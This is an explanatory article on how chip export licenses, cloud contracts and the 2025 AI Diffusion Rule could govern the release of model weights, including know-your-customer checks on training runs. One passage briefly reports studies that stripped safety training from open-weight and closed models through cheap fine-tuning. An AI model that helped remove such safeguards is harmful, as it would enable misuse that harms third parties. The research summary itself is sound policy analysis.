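# Weight-release conditions in cloud compute contracts and chip export licenses

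## What a weight-release condition is and why it would be attached to computing power

A weight-release condition is a term that makes a developer's access to computing power depend on how it secures, transfers or publishes the AI models it trains with that power. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which most developers buy from a few chip companies or rent from compute providers such as cloud operators. A supplier could refuse to deliver, or a government that regulates it could block delivery, until the developer accepts obligations covering the finished model. The condition links the supply of hardware to the publication of software, which law and commerce usually treat separately.

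### Weights, and why a release is final

A weight-release condition tries to govern a file of numbers. An AI model uses a very long series of numerical values to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output, and training adjusts those values over many examples. *Background*, a chapter of a July 2024 report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), defines these learned values as the model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run and modify the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, so customers can only send in questions and get answers back. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called an open release.

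After an open release, the developer can no longer withdraw access to the model, moderate its use or see how it is used. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but people who already have the file can share it elsewhere. Sometimes there is no central copy to delete. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer network with no central operator. Takedown demands may work slightly better for very large models because, as NTIA notes, these are more likely to run in commercial data centers.

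People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments that did this. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues got a similar result with only about a hundred training examples. Zhan and colleagues removed the protections from a closed model as well, through the customization service its developer offered. A developer can shut down such a service, but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

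### One release against many refusals

If several developers hold models of similar ability and all but one keep the weights private, anyone who wants the capability for harm can use the published model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists this problem among the risks of open release. The other developers' restraint therefore prevents very little harm.

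Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When each member of a group can act alone and follows its own judgment of the common good, the group acts more often than is optimal. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a release is safe, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will go ahead with it.

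AI developers are now close enough in capability that one company withholding its weights may make little difference. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On questions about practical knowledge relevant to biological threats, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. On that measure, withholding the weights would have changed little. The main argument for a weight-release condition is that, if every compute supplier imposed it on every developer, one rule would replace many separate decisions. By the same logic, the rule would become less effective as soon as one capable developer trained a model outside it.

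There is also a serious argument that withholding weights can hurt the wrong people. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models how long different groups take to find a substitute for a withheld model, whether by stealing it, copying its behavior or waiting for a foreign release. Each group finds one at a constant rate λ per year, so the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). An open release at that date would add the same share of the model's usefulness for the group. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software. After one year, release would add about 39% of the model's usefulness for the adversaries and about 50% for the defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get a substitute, would gain nearly all of it.

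Those rates are assumed, not measured, and in Commey's wider model each of four release policies comes out best for some inputs in the range. Still, the exercise shows the benefit of a weight-release condition fairly well. The condition keeps capability away from people who lack the means to get it elsewhere, until someone else publishes an equivalent. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, from the same 2024 report, advised against restricting open weights at that time and recommended building the capacity to monitor them and respond. Where a government should draw the line today is disputed, and understanding how a condition works does not resolve that dispute.

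### Why computing power

Chips are easier for a government to control than weights, which are files. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out the properties that make chips easier to control, and Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) restated the case for a general audience in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*. A cluster big enough to train an advanced model uses a lot of power and is hard to hide. Chips are physical goods, so a seller can deliver them to one buyer and refuse another. Regulators can count them and rate their speed. Very few companies design the chips, manufacture them or build the machines that make them.

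Timing is another reason to attach the condition to computing power. The developer needs that power before the weights exist, when the supplier can still refuse to provide it. Once training ends, the developer has a file it can copy in an afternoon, and the supplier's remaining leverage is the developer's need for machines to run this model and train the next one.

The drawback of writing the term early is that nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do, so the term has to rest on a proxy. This is usually training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act places extra requirements on models above 10^25. The proxy is rough. Heim and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level,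 took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, so a threshold set for chatbots would miss a dangerous specialist model of that size. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for any given ability, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Heim and colleagues also warn that control over computing power can be abused by whoever holds it, and they would reserve advance restrictions for harms so large that no one could compensate for them afterwards.

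Suppliers may not want to impose weight-release conditions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* counts Nvidia, whose chips dominate AI training, among the companies that favor open weights. A chip seller with that view has little reason to ban open release in its sales terms, so the pressure would probably have to come from a government.

### What a term could demand

Most of what a supplier might ask of a customer falls into four kinds of duty. In the illustrative clauses below, a "covered model" is any model that the customer trains wholly or partly on the supplied hardware.

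| Kind of term | Model clause |
|---|---|
| Security of weights | The customer shall keep the weights of every covered model encrypted and under strict access controls, and shall report any suspected theft within 72 hours. |
| No open release above a threshold | The customer shall not offer for public download the weights of any covered model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. |
| Limits on transfer | The customer shall not give a copy of a covered model's weights to any third party that has not accepted these terms in writing. |
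| Audit rights | On 30 days' notice, the customer shall let an independent auditor inspect its training records and the systems that hold the weights. |

Each clause leaves a different gap. A security clause is aimed at theft, so a developer that publishes its weights on purpose might argue that the clause does not apply. A ban on open release alone would let the developer sell the weights to a company that then publishes them. The transfer clause formally rules this out, but *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* observes that agreements restricting what recipients do with weights often fail in practice to stop unauthorized distribution. Audit rights only give the supplier some chance of detecting a breach of the other terms.

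The definition of a covered model matters because a developer could do most of the training on the supplied machines, finish elsewhere or merge the result with another model, and then argue that the published weights are not the ones the contract covers. The definition includes the word "partly" to prevent this, but it therefore also covers models that used very little of the supplier's computing power.

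### Where the term could sit, and who could punish a breach

The most familiar place for a weight-release condition is a cloud contract between a compute provider and a developer. If the developer breaks the condition, the provider can suspend the service, end the contract or sue. Cutting off service is a more credible threat than suing, because damages ordinarily compensate the provider's own loss, and the harm from a released model would fall mostly on third parties. A government that is not a party to the contract cannot ordinarily enforce it, unless a separate law requires the provider to include the condition and police it.

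The second place for the term is an export license for chips, where it is a duty to the state. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US controls on exports of civilian and dual-use technology, enforces it. BIS can fine violators or cut them off from US technology, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

Governments also give computing time away. The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource pilot offers researchers access to publicly supported machines, and the awarding agency could attach a condition on releasing model weights. If a recipient broke the condition, the agency could stop the allocation, refuse the next one and, where the award terms allow, recover the cost. These awards go mainly to researchers, whose funders usually want them to publish their results, so a ban on open release would conflict with the program's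 usual purpose.

### How a US export license works

The export license carries the heaviest penalties of these instruments, and its procedure is the least familiar. It permits the holder to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a particular use under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

BIS gives controlled items a code on the Commerce Control List, which has specific entries for advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them. Chips made in Taiwan with US technology can also be controlled under a foreign direct product rule. Whether a listed item needs a license depends on its destination and recipient. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS reminded exporters that supplying advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China requires a license, even if the company is in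 another country.

The seller applies, describing the item, its use and every party to the deal. Under BIS's *Part 750*, the portion of the EAR on processing licenses, the agency examines the reliability of each party and may refer the case to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. They have 30 days to recommend denial or approval, with or without conditions. Disagreements can go through a series of committees up to the President. The whole process has a limit of 90 days, which excludes certain steps, including the time BIS spends asking the applicant to accept proposed conditions. BIS and the applicant can therefore negotiate conditions in practice.

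A license covers only the transaction described in the application. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a buyer therefore may not resell or transfer the goods unless that permission was requested. A license can also carry conditions. A Federal Register (2026) notice from January on chip sales to China gives typical examples: the recipient must screen its own customers to keep out unauthorized remote users, an outside laboratory must test each shipment, and total shipments may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers. These conditions all concern chips and customers. Part 750 has no closed list of subjects for conditions, so its text does not rule out a condition on model weights, though other law might.

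Two details of the licensing procedure would weaken such a condition. First, the license holder is normally the exporter, here the chip seller, and BIS makes the exporter responsible for telling the other parties in writing which conditions apply to them. A duty over weights would have to pass from the chip seller to the data center operator and then to the developer renting the machines. Second, if BIS later drops the license requirement for the chip, the parties are no longer bound by the license's conditions, although they remain liable for earlier violations. Chips lose their strategic value within a few years, and a duty over weights would end when the control on the chips ended, regardless of what the weights could still do.

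While a license condition applies, the penalties for breaking it are severe. Under BIS's enforcement rules, *Part 764*, any action contrary to a license is a violation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporter Penalized for Shipments to Restricted Chinese Entity* gives the maximum civil penalty per violation as $364,992 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a billion-dollar chip order, that would be $2 billion. Willful violations can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also bar a company from receiving items under the EAR and revoke any license without notice. Losing the supply of US chips would probably hurt a developer that depends on them more than the fine would.

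This licensing system has a large gap because BIS mainly defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, which excludes moving goods within the country. A chip sold by a US company to a US data center therefore ordinarily needs no license, so there is no license to attach a condition to. Renting out machines was a second gap for years, because BIS had advised that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a November 2026 rule departs from that position. Publication is a third gap, since technology and software that are already public generally fall outside the EAR.

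### Three tests

A rule can sound like a weight-release condition without being one, so it helps to ask whether it covers model weights at all and who could enforce it. A developer can obey every rule about where its chips are kept and which customers it may serve, and still publish its model's weights. A duty that binds only the chip seller gives nobody a direct claim against the developer that holds the weights.

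A breach may be hard to detect. An open release is publicly visible, but the published file does not include a record of the machines that produced it, and compute providers ordinarily see little of what their customers run. If a developer privately gives a copy to a third party, there may be no public trace.

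## The proposal to make cloud providers check their customers' training runs

Compute providers cannot normally read their customers' code or data, but they know who pays, how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued that the US government could build on that knowledge by making providers identify any customer who rents enough computing power to train a leading model. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, worked out what else a provider could do for a regulator and whether existing technology allowed it.

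The US Commerce Department and the California legislature each tried to turn parts of the idea into law, but neither proposal has taken effect. Their requirements for compute providers would not have restricted what a developer did with finished weights. A provider that wanted to impose such a restriction would still need these checks to know which customers are training large models.

### The banking model

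Know-your-customer checks come from banking. US banks must identify their customers, find out who ultimately owns a corporate customer, watch for unusual activity and report it to the government. Egan and Heim proposed similar duties for compute providers, but only for customers whose training compute exceeds a threshold. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the compute used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4, and reviewing it regularly.

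A customer above the threshold would give the provider proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and owners, and a general description of how it planned to use the computing power. The provider would check the names against sanctions and export-control lists and keep records. It would also report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government, for example because the source of their money was unclear.

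Egan and Heim preferred this to tighter controls on chip sales. A seller cannot recall an exported chip or control what the buyer does with it, while a cloud provider can stop a rental at any time and see how much computing power the customer has used. They also opposed a complete ban on cloud access for Chinese customers, which they thought would be hard to enforce, take business from US cloud companies, and push China to build its own capacity or find other suppliers. They wanted to require licenses for providing large amounts of computing power to companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign parties under special export restrictions.

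The banking precedent also shows how such a scheme can fail. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports and to more evasion. Customers split large cash transactions into smaller ones to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring.

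### Four roles, and what each would do about weights

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for a compute provider: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

As a securer, the provider protects weights from thieves. It guards the building, updates firmware, keeps customers' workloads apart and runs firewalls, while the customer manages its own staff and access rules. Heim and colleagues think that this combination, done well, stops most opportunistic attackers but is almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hacking groups. They suggest that regulators set stricter security standards for providers able to host frontier training. Of the four roles, this one has the most to do with weights, but it does not stop a developer from choosing to publish them.

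As a record keeper, the provider would store information about who its customers are and how much computing power they use. The records would not cover the weights. If a model later caused harm, investigators could use the records to help trace it to the company that trained it. In many cases, the provider would hand over the records only when a warrant or regulation required it.

A verifier checks the customer's claims against what the machines are doing. If a customer declares that it is training several small models, each below a reporting threshold, the provider could check whether the pattern of use looks more like one large run. It could also refuse to start a very large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. These checks take place before and during training and do not cover what happens to the weights afterwards.

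Enforcement means limiting or cutting off a customer's computing power, which a provider can easily do to an account. Acting against a particular model is much harder because the provider cannot tell which model is running without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues give three examples of enforcement: turning away a developer that lacks a required license, refusing to run an unlicensed model, and disabling a system that spreads like a computer worm. None of these penalizes publishing weights. They also suggest that providers could add rules on AI development to their terms of service. A weight-release condition would fit there, but they describe those rules only broadly, as covering safety and responsible practice.

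Egan and Heim come closer to a condition on weight security. In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including some on cybersecurity. If the government made those commitments mandatory, a cloud provider could ask customers to confirm that they met the standards before granting them access. The provider would only be checking compliance with a duty imposed by a separate law.

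Egan and Heim also mention a blunter idea from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI. He wanted the United States to reserve its most advanced chips for buyers who agreed to minimum AI standards. Like a weight-release condition, this would make access depend on accepting rules, but his proposal left open what those rules would be.

### What a provider can see

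Between October 2023 and February 2024, Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial compute providers, large and small, about the data they collect. The table summarizes what they found in these interviews and in public documents such as privacy policies.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is, although a customer can falsify much of this |
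| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done; very hard to falsify |
| Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Which machines are working together, and whether the job looks like training |
| Activity inside each chip and its memory | At some providers | A closer count of operations |
| Code, training data, model settings | No | What the model is and what it learned from |

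Large training runs use computers and networks in a recognizable way. In 2024, a frontier run typically kept tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The machines exchanged data with each other in regular patterns and sent little to the outside world. By contrast, a service that answers users' questions communicates with the internet all day, and its load rises and falls with demand.

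Software can learn to tell such patterns apart. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which classifiers distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using data about the machines running them. The data came from more than 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT. Heim and colleagues doubt the result would hold in a commercial data center, because researchers in this field have mostly run the test jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and nobody was trying to hide anything.

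Even 95% accuracy might not be enough. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large jobs a year, ten of them frontier training runs, and its classifier misclassifies 5% of each group. It would catch nine or ten of the frontier runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest combining the classifier with a declaration from the customer, and following up by hand when the result is uncertain.

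The provider cannot see what data the customer is using, how capable the model is or what the customer wants it for. A customer training a weather model and one training a model that finds security holes in software might have similar bills and power use.

It is also hard for providers to tell from outgoing traffic whether a developer is about to publish a model's weights. Providers measure how much data flows out, so they could notice the transfer of a model with a trillion weights, which takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per weight. But a developer moving the model to its own servers would produce the same traffic.

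Special hardware may eventually narrow the gap. Some recent processors, including Nvidia's H100, have a protected area where customers can run a job and then prove a specific fact about it, such as that they ran a certain safety test on the model, without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues considered this promising but noted that nobody had fully tested it in commercial use.

### From a bill to a number of operations

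A provider can estimate the size of a training run by multiplying four numbers:

operations = chips × peak rate × utilization × seconds

The peak rate is the most operations one chip can do in a second. For an H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, it is about 0.99 × 10^15. Utilization is the share of that peak which a real job achieves, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 40% utilization, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in a 90-day run (7.8 million seconds), so reaching 10^26 operations takes roughly 32,500 chips.

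In billing terms, that is about 70 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim propose that the provider keep a running count and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, which here would be reached on days 45 and 72. The provider would cut off any customer that reached the threshold without passing the identity check.

Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases. Most customers use far less than the threshold, and the few who exceed it usually know from the start that they will. They also need thousands of scarce chips in one place, so they have to negotiate with a sales team in advance.

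The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Heim and colleagues estimate that the same 10^26 operations in 90 days would require around 60,000 H100s, nearly twice as many. They assume 34% utilization, which on its own would raise the count only to about 38,000. Their estimate therefore also implies a lower peak rate, about 0.63 × 10^15 operations a second per chip. A provider that knows only chips and hours has to choose both values itself, and its choice could determine whether a customer falls above or below the threshold.

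Billing data are better at ruling customers out. A customer with fewer than about 13,000 H100s could not have performed 10^26 operations in 90 days, even if every chip ran at its peak without a pause. This limit assumes 16-bit numbers. The chip works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a customer using those would need only about half as many chips.

### What blurs the estimate

Only part of a customer's computing goes into the final model, because developers also run experiments and abandon or restart some attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that the total can be two to four times the amount used to train the final model. A customer that has used 10^26 operations may therefore have trained its model with only a quarter of that, well below a 10^26 threshold.

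Running a finished model, called inference, adds to the count too. A company with a popular chatbot can use 10^26 operations without training anything. Inference can also produce training data, when one model writes text that another learns from.

Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Making the attempts is the same kind of computing as answering users' questions, so much of the run can look like inference to the cloud provider. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably recognize inference and pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. They placed reinforcement learning in a later refinement stage that uses smaller data sets. Developers have since devoted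 much more computing power to reinforcement learning, which makes that judgment less reassuring. A rule also has to specify whether the operations used to make the attempts count as training.

A developer can also divide a run between providers so that no single provider sees the total. To catch runs that move from one provider to the next, Heim and colleagues recommend also monitoring the rate of computing. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs about 1.3 × 10^19 operations a second, and a provider can notice a customer using a cluster that fast even if the customer leaves after a month. Using several sites at once would lower the rate at each. In 2024 this was difficult because large-scale training needed chips in one place with very fast connections, but it gets easier as developers improve at linking distant data centers.

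Providers could catch more of these cases by comparing customer records, although US antitrust law may limit what competitors can share. Egan and Heim note that the antitrust authorities have already accepted companies sharing information on cyber threats. Egan and Heim also point to cryptographic methods that let two companies identify their shared customers without revealing the others.

A provider mostly learns the largest model a customer could have trained. Only the developer knows which operations went into which model. A ban on publishing models above 10^26 operations would therefore have to rely on the developer's statement, and the provider would check whether it was plausible.

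### The 2024 federal proposal

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, on January 29, 2024. It applied to US providers of "infrastructure as a service", which rent out processing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. President Trump's executive order of January 2021 had called for identity checks because foreign hackers were renting US servers briefly and then moving to others. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also called for reports on foreign customers who train large AI models.

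The identity checks would have covered every foreign customer, however small. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). Before opening an account, a provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, payment details, contact information and IP addresses, and to identify anyone who controlled the customer or owned at least 25% of it. Accounts held and owned entirely by US persons would have been exempt.

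A provider would have had to report a foreign customer's training run within 15 days of learning about it if the run could produce a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Commerce was to publish the technical definition of such models separately; the 2023 order used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a law firm's analysis, explains that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability and could be inferred from willful blindness, such as a provider's refusal to look.

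The reporting duty also covered deals other than ordinary rentals. In one example in AGORA's copy, a US company invests in a foreign developer partly by giving it cloud credits. The company must file a report if it has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train a model of this kind. In another, a US company training a model for a foreign client must report the transaction if it realizes partway through that the model will meet the definition.

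Each report had to describe the policies for storing trained weights securely and controlling access to them, along with the estimated number of operations, the expected dates and the type of chip. It also had to list any security incident in the previous four years that had given someone unauthorized access to weights or source code. The text does not specify whether this meant the provider's security or the customer's.

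The reporting section required only disclosure. It set no minimum level of security, so a provider could have complied by truthfully describing poor protection. It also did not require the provider to state whether the customer planned to publish the model. BIS could have asked follow-up questions about national security risks, which might have covered a planned release, but the answers would not have obliged the customer to do anything. A foreign developer could have trained a model, let its provider file the report and then published the weights without breaking the reporting rules.

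Another part of the proposal might have allowed a condition on weights. The Secretary of Commerce could have banned or "impose[d] conditions on" the accounts of foreign persons with a record of using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or of customers in countries where many people did so. The text does not limit what those conditions could cover. But the Secretary could have acted only on evidence of malicious cyber activity, and each measure would have expired after 365 days unless renewed. Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later. The powers did not cover models developed inside the United States.

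### SB 1047's duties for computing clusters

California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced in February 2024, applied mainly to developers. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have placed duties on companies that operate large computing clusters. The bill applied to "covered models". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, an early version defined these mainly as models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

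According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, a cluster operator needed written procedures for any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and had to assess whether the customer intended to train one. ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* lists the other duties. The operator had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and contact details, keep the internet addresses used to reach the cluster, and store the records for at least seven years. It also had to be able to shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run models.

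The cluster duties applied to customers in general, so they would have covered the domestic developers that the federal proposal left out. The operator would also have had to ask about intended training before the customer started work, when it could still refuse. But the duties went less far than the federal text on weights, since the operator would not have had to ask how the customer protected its weights or whether it would publish them. The shutdown capability would have stopped work on the operator's own machines but would not have affected copies of the model elsewhere.

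The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists it as defunct.

### Objections and replies

Many of the objections predate the AI provisions. Commerce asked for comments on customer checks in 2021 and received 21 responses. The Bureau of Industry and Security summarized them in the 2024 proposal without attributing arguments to particular commenters. Most commenters who discussed costs expected them to be substantial. Commerce agreed that some providers would face new costs and proposed to let each provider adapt its checks to its size and risks. It also proposed to exempt providers with good programs against abuse.

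Some commenters thought the checks would fail because capable hackers know how to get around them. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the goal of keeping foreign hackers off US servers but argued the proposed measures would be ineffective. This is a serious objection to checks on every foreign account, because a hacker needs only one cheap server for a few days and can rent it under a borrowed name.

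This objection is weaker against checks on frontier training, where a customer needs thousands of chips and signs a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. A determined government could still hide behind a shell company. Heim and colleagues suggest doing what banks sometimes do, which is to commission intelligence reports on the real owners of risky customers. This would be far too expensive for millions of small accounts but manageable for a few dozen large ones.

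Commenters asked Commerce to respect European and Californian data protection law. Commerce replied that those laws either did not protect the information it wanted or allowed exceptions for this kind of collection. Heim and colleagues add that data protection law mainly covers individuals, while the relevant customers are companies.

That reply leaves out trade secrets. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that detailed measurements of a training run can reveal something about how a developer works. Cloud companies sell their services partly on the promise that they will not inspect what customers do. Egan and Heim expected industry to react strongly to any deeper inspection, and cited Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI as an example of how such conflicts can go. They therefore limited their scheme to chip-hours and similar data that providers already hold. The US Constitution also limits the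 inspections that the US government can order.

Commenters also warned that the Secretary's power to restrict accounts would drive foreign customers to foreign cloud companies. The proposal would have required the Secretary to consider competitive harm to US providers before using that power. For the longer term, Egan and Heim proposed persuading allies to adopt the same checks, and threatening to withhold US chips if persuasion failed. Their plan therefore works best while other countries still depend on those chips.

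Heim and colleagues limited their argument to frontier AI and did not defend the federal proposal's checks on all foreign customers. They noted that a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had criticized those checks as ineffective, intrusive and bad for US competitiveness. For frontier AI, they wanted to go further than Commerce and check domestic developers too. Objections about cost and privacy are much weaker against this scheme because it would affect so few customers. Evasion remains a problem, because the customers with the strongest reasons to evade the checks would also have the most money to do so.

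### Where the federal proposal stands

BIS took comments until April 29, 2024, and appears not to have issued a final rule. AGORA still listed the rule as proposed when it collected the text in March 2025. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a page that follows Federal Register documents, also shows no matching final rule, but the page is undated and incomplete.

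In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for the training reports. He left the 2021 order on identity checks in place, so Commerce could in principle still finish that part of the rule. BIS has since added customer checks to the export regulations through a separate January 2026 rule on chip sales to China.

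## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule put model weights under export control, a year after BIS proposed customer checks for cloud companies. It is the only US regulation that has covered chip exports and weights together. It required a license to send either abroad, but openly releasing weights remained legal. Data center owners could get chips more easily if they accepted duties that included securing model weights and limiting where the weights were sent.

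BIS wanted to keep the most advanced models away from hostile governments and terrorist groups. They could steal a finished model or train their own, so controlling only chips or only weights would have left them another way to get one. BIS thought diversion was a bigger danger with weights than with chips, because a thief can instantly send copies anywhere in the world.

### Chips and the country list

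The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, were listed as trusted destinations. Companies based in these countries could generally get advanced chips there without a license after certifying how they would use them. China, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau stayed under existing strict controls. BIS capped imports by all other countries, including India, Brazil and Poland.

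BIS expressed the cap in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, which is roughly 989 trillion operations a second multiplied by the 16 bits in each number. Each capped country could receive 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A buyer could also import about 1,700 H100s a year under a separate exception for small orders.

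Under the cap, a single buyer that secured most of its country's allocation could still have trained a frontier model, because about 32,500 H100s are enough for a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations. To restrict where such a model went next, BIS also needed a control on its weights.

### The license requirement for weights

BIS added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List to cover the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Fine-tuning and other later training counted toward the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not. Exporting these weights to any country, or transferring them between parties within a foreign country, required a license.

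BIS again used training compute as a proxy for what a model could do, and said it would consider better measures as they became available. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models trained with less compute were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered equivalents. Government experts expected the generation of models above that threshold to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

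For recipients based outside the listed countries, BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant overcame that presumption. BIS reasoned that a terrorist organization that obtained the weights once might keep the model's full capabilities permanently, and that the weights are so easy to copy that it would be hard to stop them from spreading further.

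An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization exempted most transfers among allies from the license requirement. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the rule's text, which allowed weights to go to companies based in a listed country if the facility storing them met three paragraphs of security duties. The facility could be in most of the world, so a US developer could have put its model in a US-owned data center in Brazil.

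| Where the weights of a covered model would go | What the rule required |
|---|---|
| A US developer's own servers in the United States | Nothing, since this is not an export |
| A company based in a listed country, at a site outside the embargoed countries and Macau | No license if the site met the security duties |
| A company based in India, Brazil or another capped country | A license, with a presumption of denial |
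| Any recipient in China | A license, with a presumption of denial |
| Everyone, through an open release | Nothing |

US export law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. Applied strictly, this would have required AI companies to get licenses for many of their engineers, so BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the listed countries. BIS also placed no new restrictions on access through an application programming interface (API), the usual way for customers to send questions to a model on the developer's servers, so a bank in India could use the most advanced US model without holding its weights.

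### Weights trained abroad on controlled chips

A license requirement for US exports would not have covered a model trained in another country, so BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights. Such rules extend US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, and BIS already used one for chips.

Suppose a Brazilian company trained a large model in São Paulo. The company's chips were subject to the EAR because the factory in Taiwan that made them relied on US software and machinery. The new rule treated the data center as a plant, the chips as a major component of that plant, and the weights as its product. If training reached 10^26 operations, the weights also became subject to the EAR, even if no American had worked on the model and the file had never been in the United States.

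The Brazilian company could keep the model and use it in Brazil. It would need a license to send a copy to a customer in Argentina or to give one to another company in Brazil, and BIS would presume denial in both cases. Finishing the training on older, uncontrolled machines would not remove this requirement, because BIS stated that further training on other hardware would not change the weights' status. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to make the file smaller, would not change it either.

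This provision came close to a weight-release condition because the developer's duty arose from the chips it had used, but the developer did not have to agree to anything. A developer renting machines from a local cloud company might never have dealt with a US supplier or signed a form that mentioned weights. BIS would also have had to establish which chips had trained the model, which the weights file does not record.

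### Validated data centers

The validated end-user programs were the part of the rule closest to a bargain over weights. A data center owner that passed a security review could receive large numbers of chips without a separate license for each shipment. In return, the owner accepted duties, several of which concerned the models trained on its machines.

Companies based in the listed countries could apply for universal status, a single approval that covered sites almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries and Macau. They had to keep at least 75% of their computing power in the listed countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country not on the list. US companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. BIS required 180 days' notice before chips went to a new data center.

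National status was also open to companies from the capped countries, but it covered one country at a time and depended on an arrangement between that country's government and the United States. Each company could hold about 40,000 H100s' worth of chips per country in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set this allowance to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips shipped to validated companies did not count against the host country's cap, so a government had good reason to want its local companies approved.

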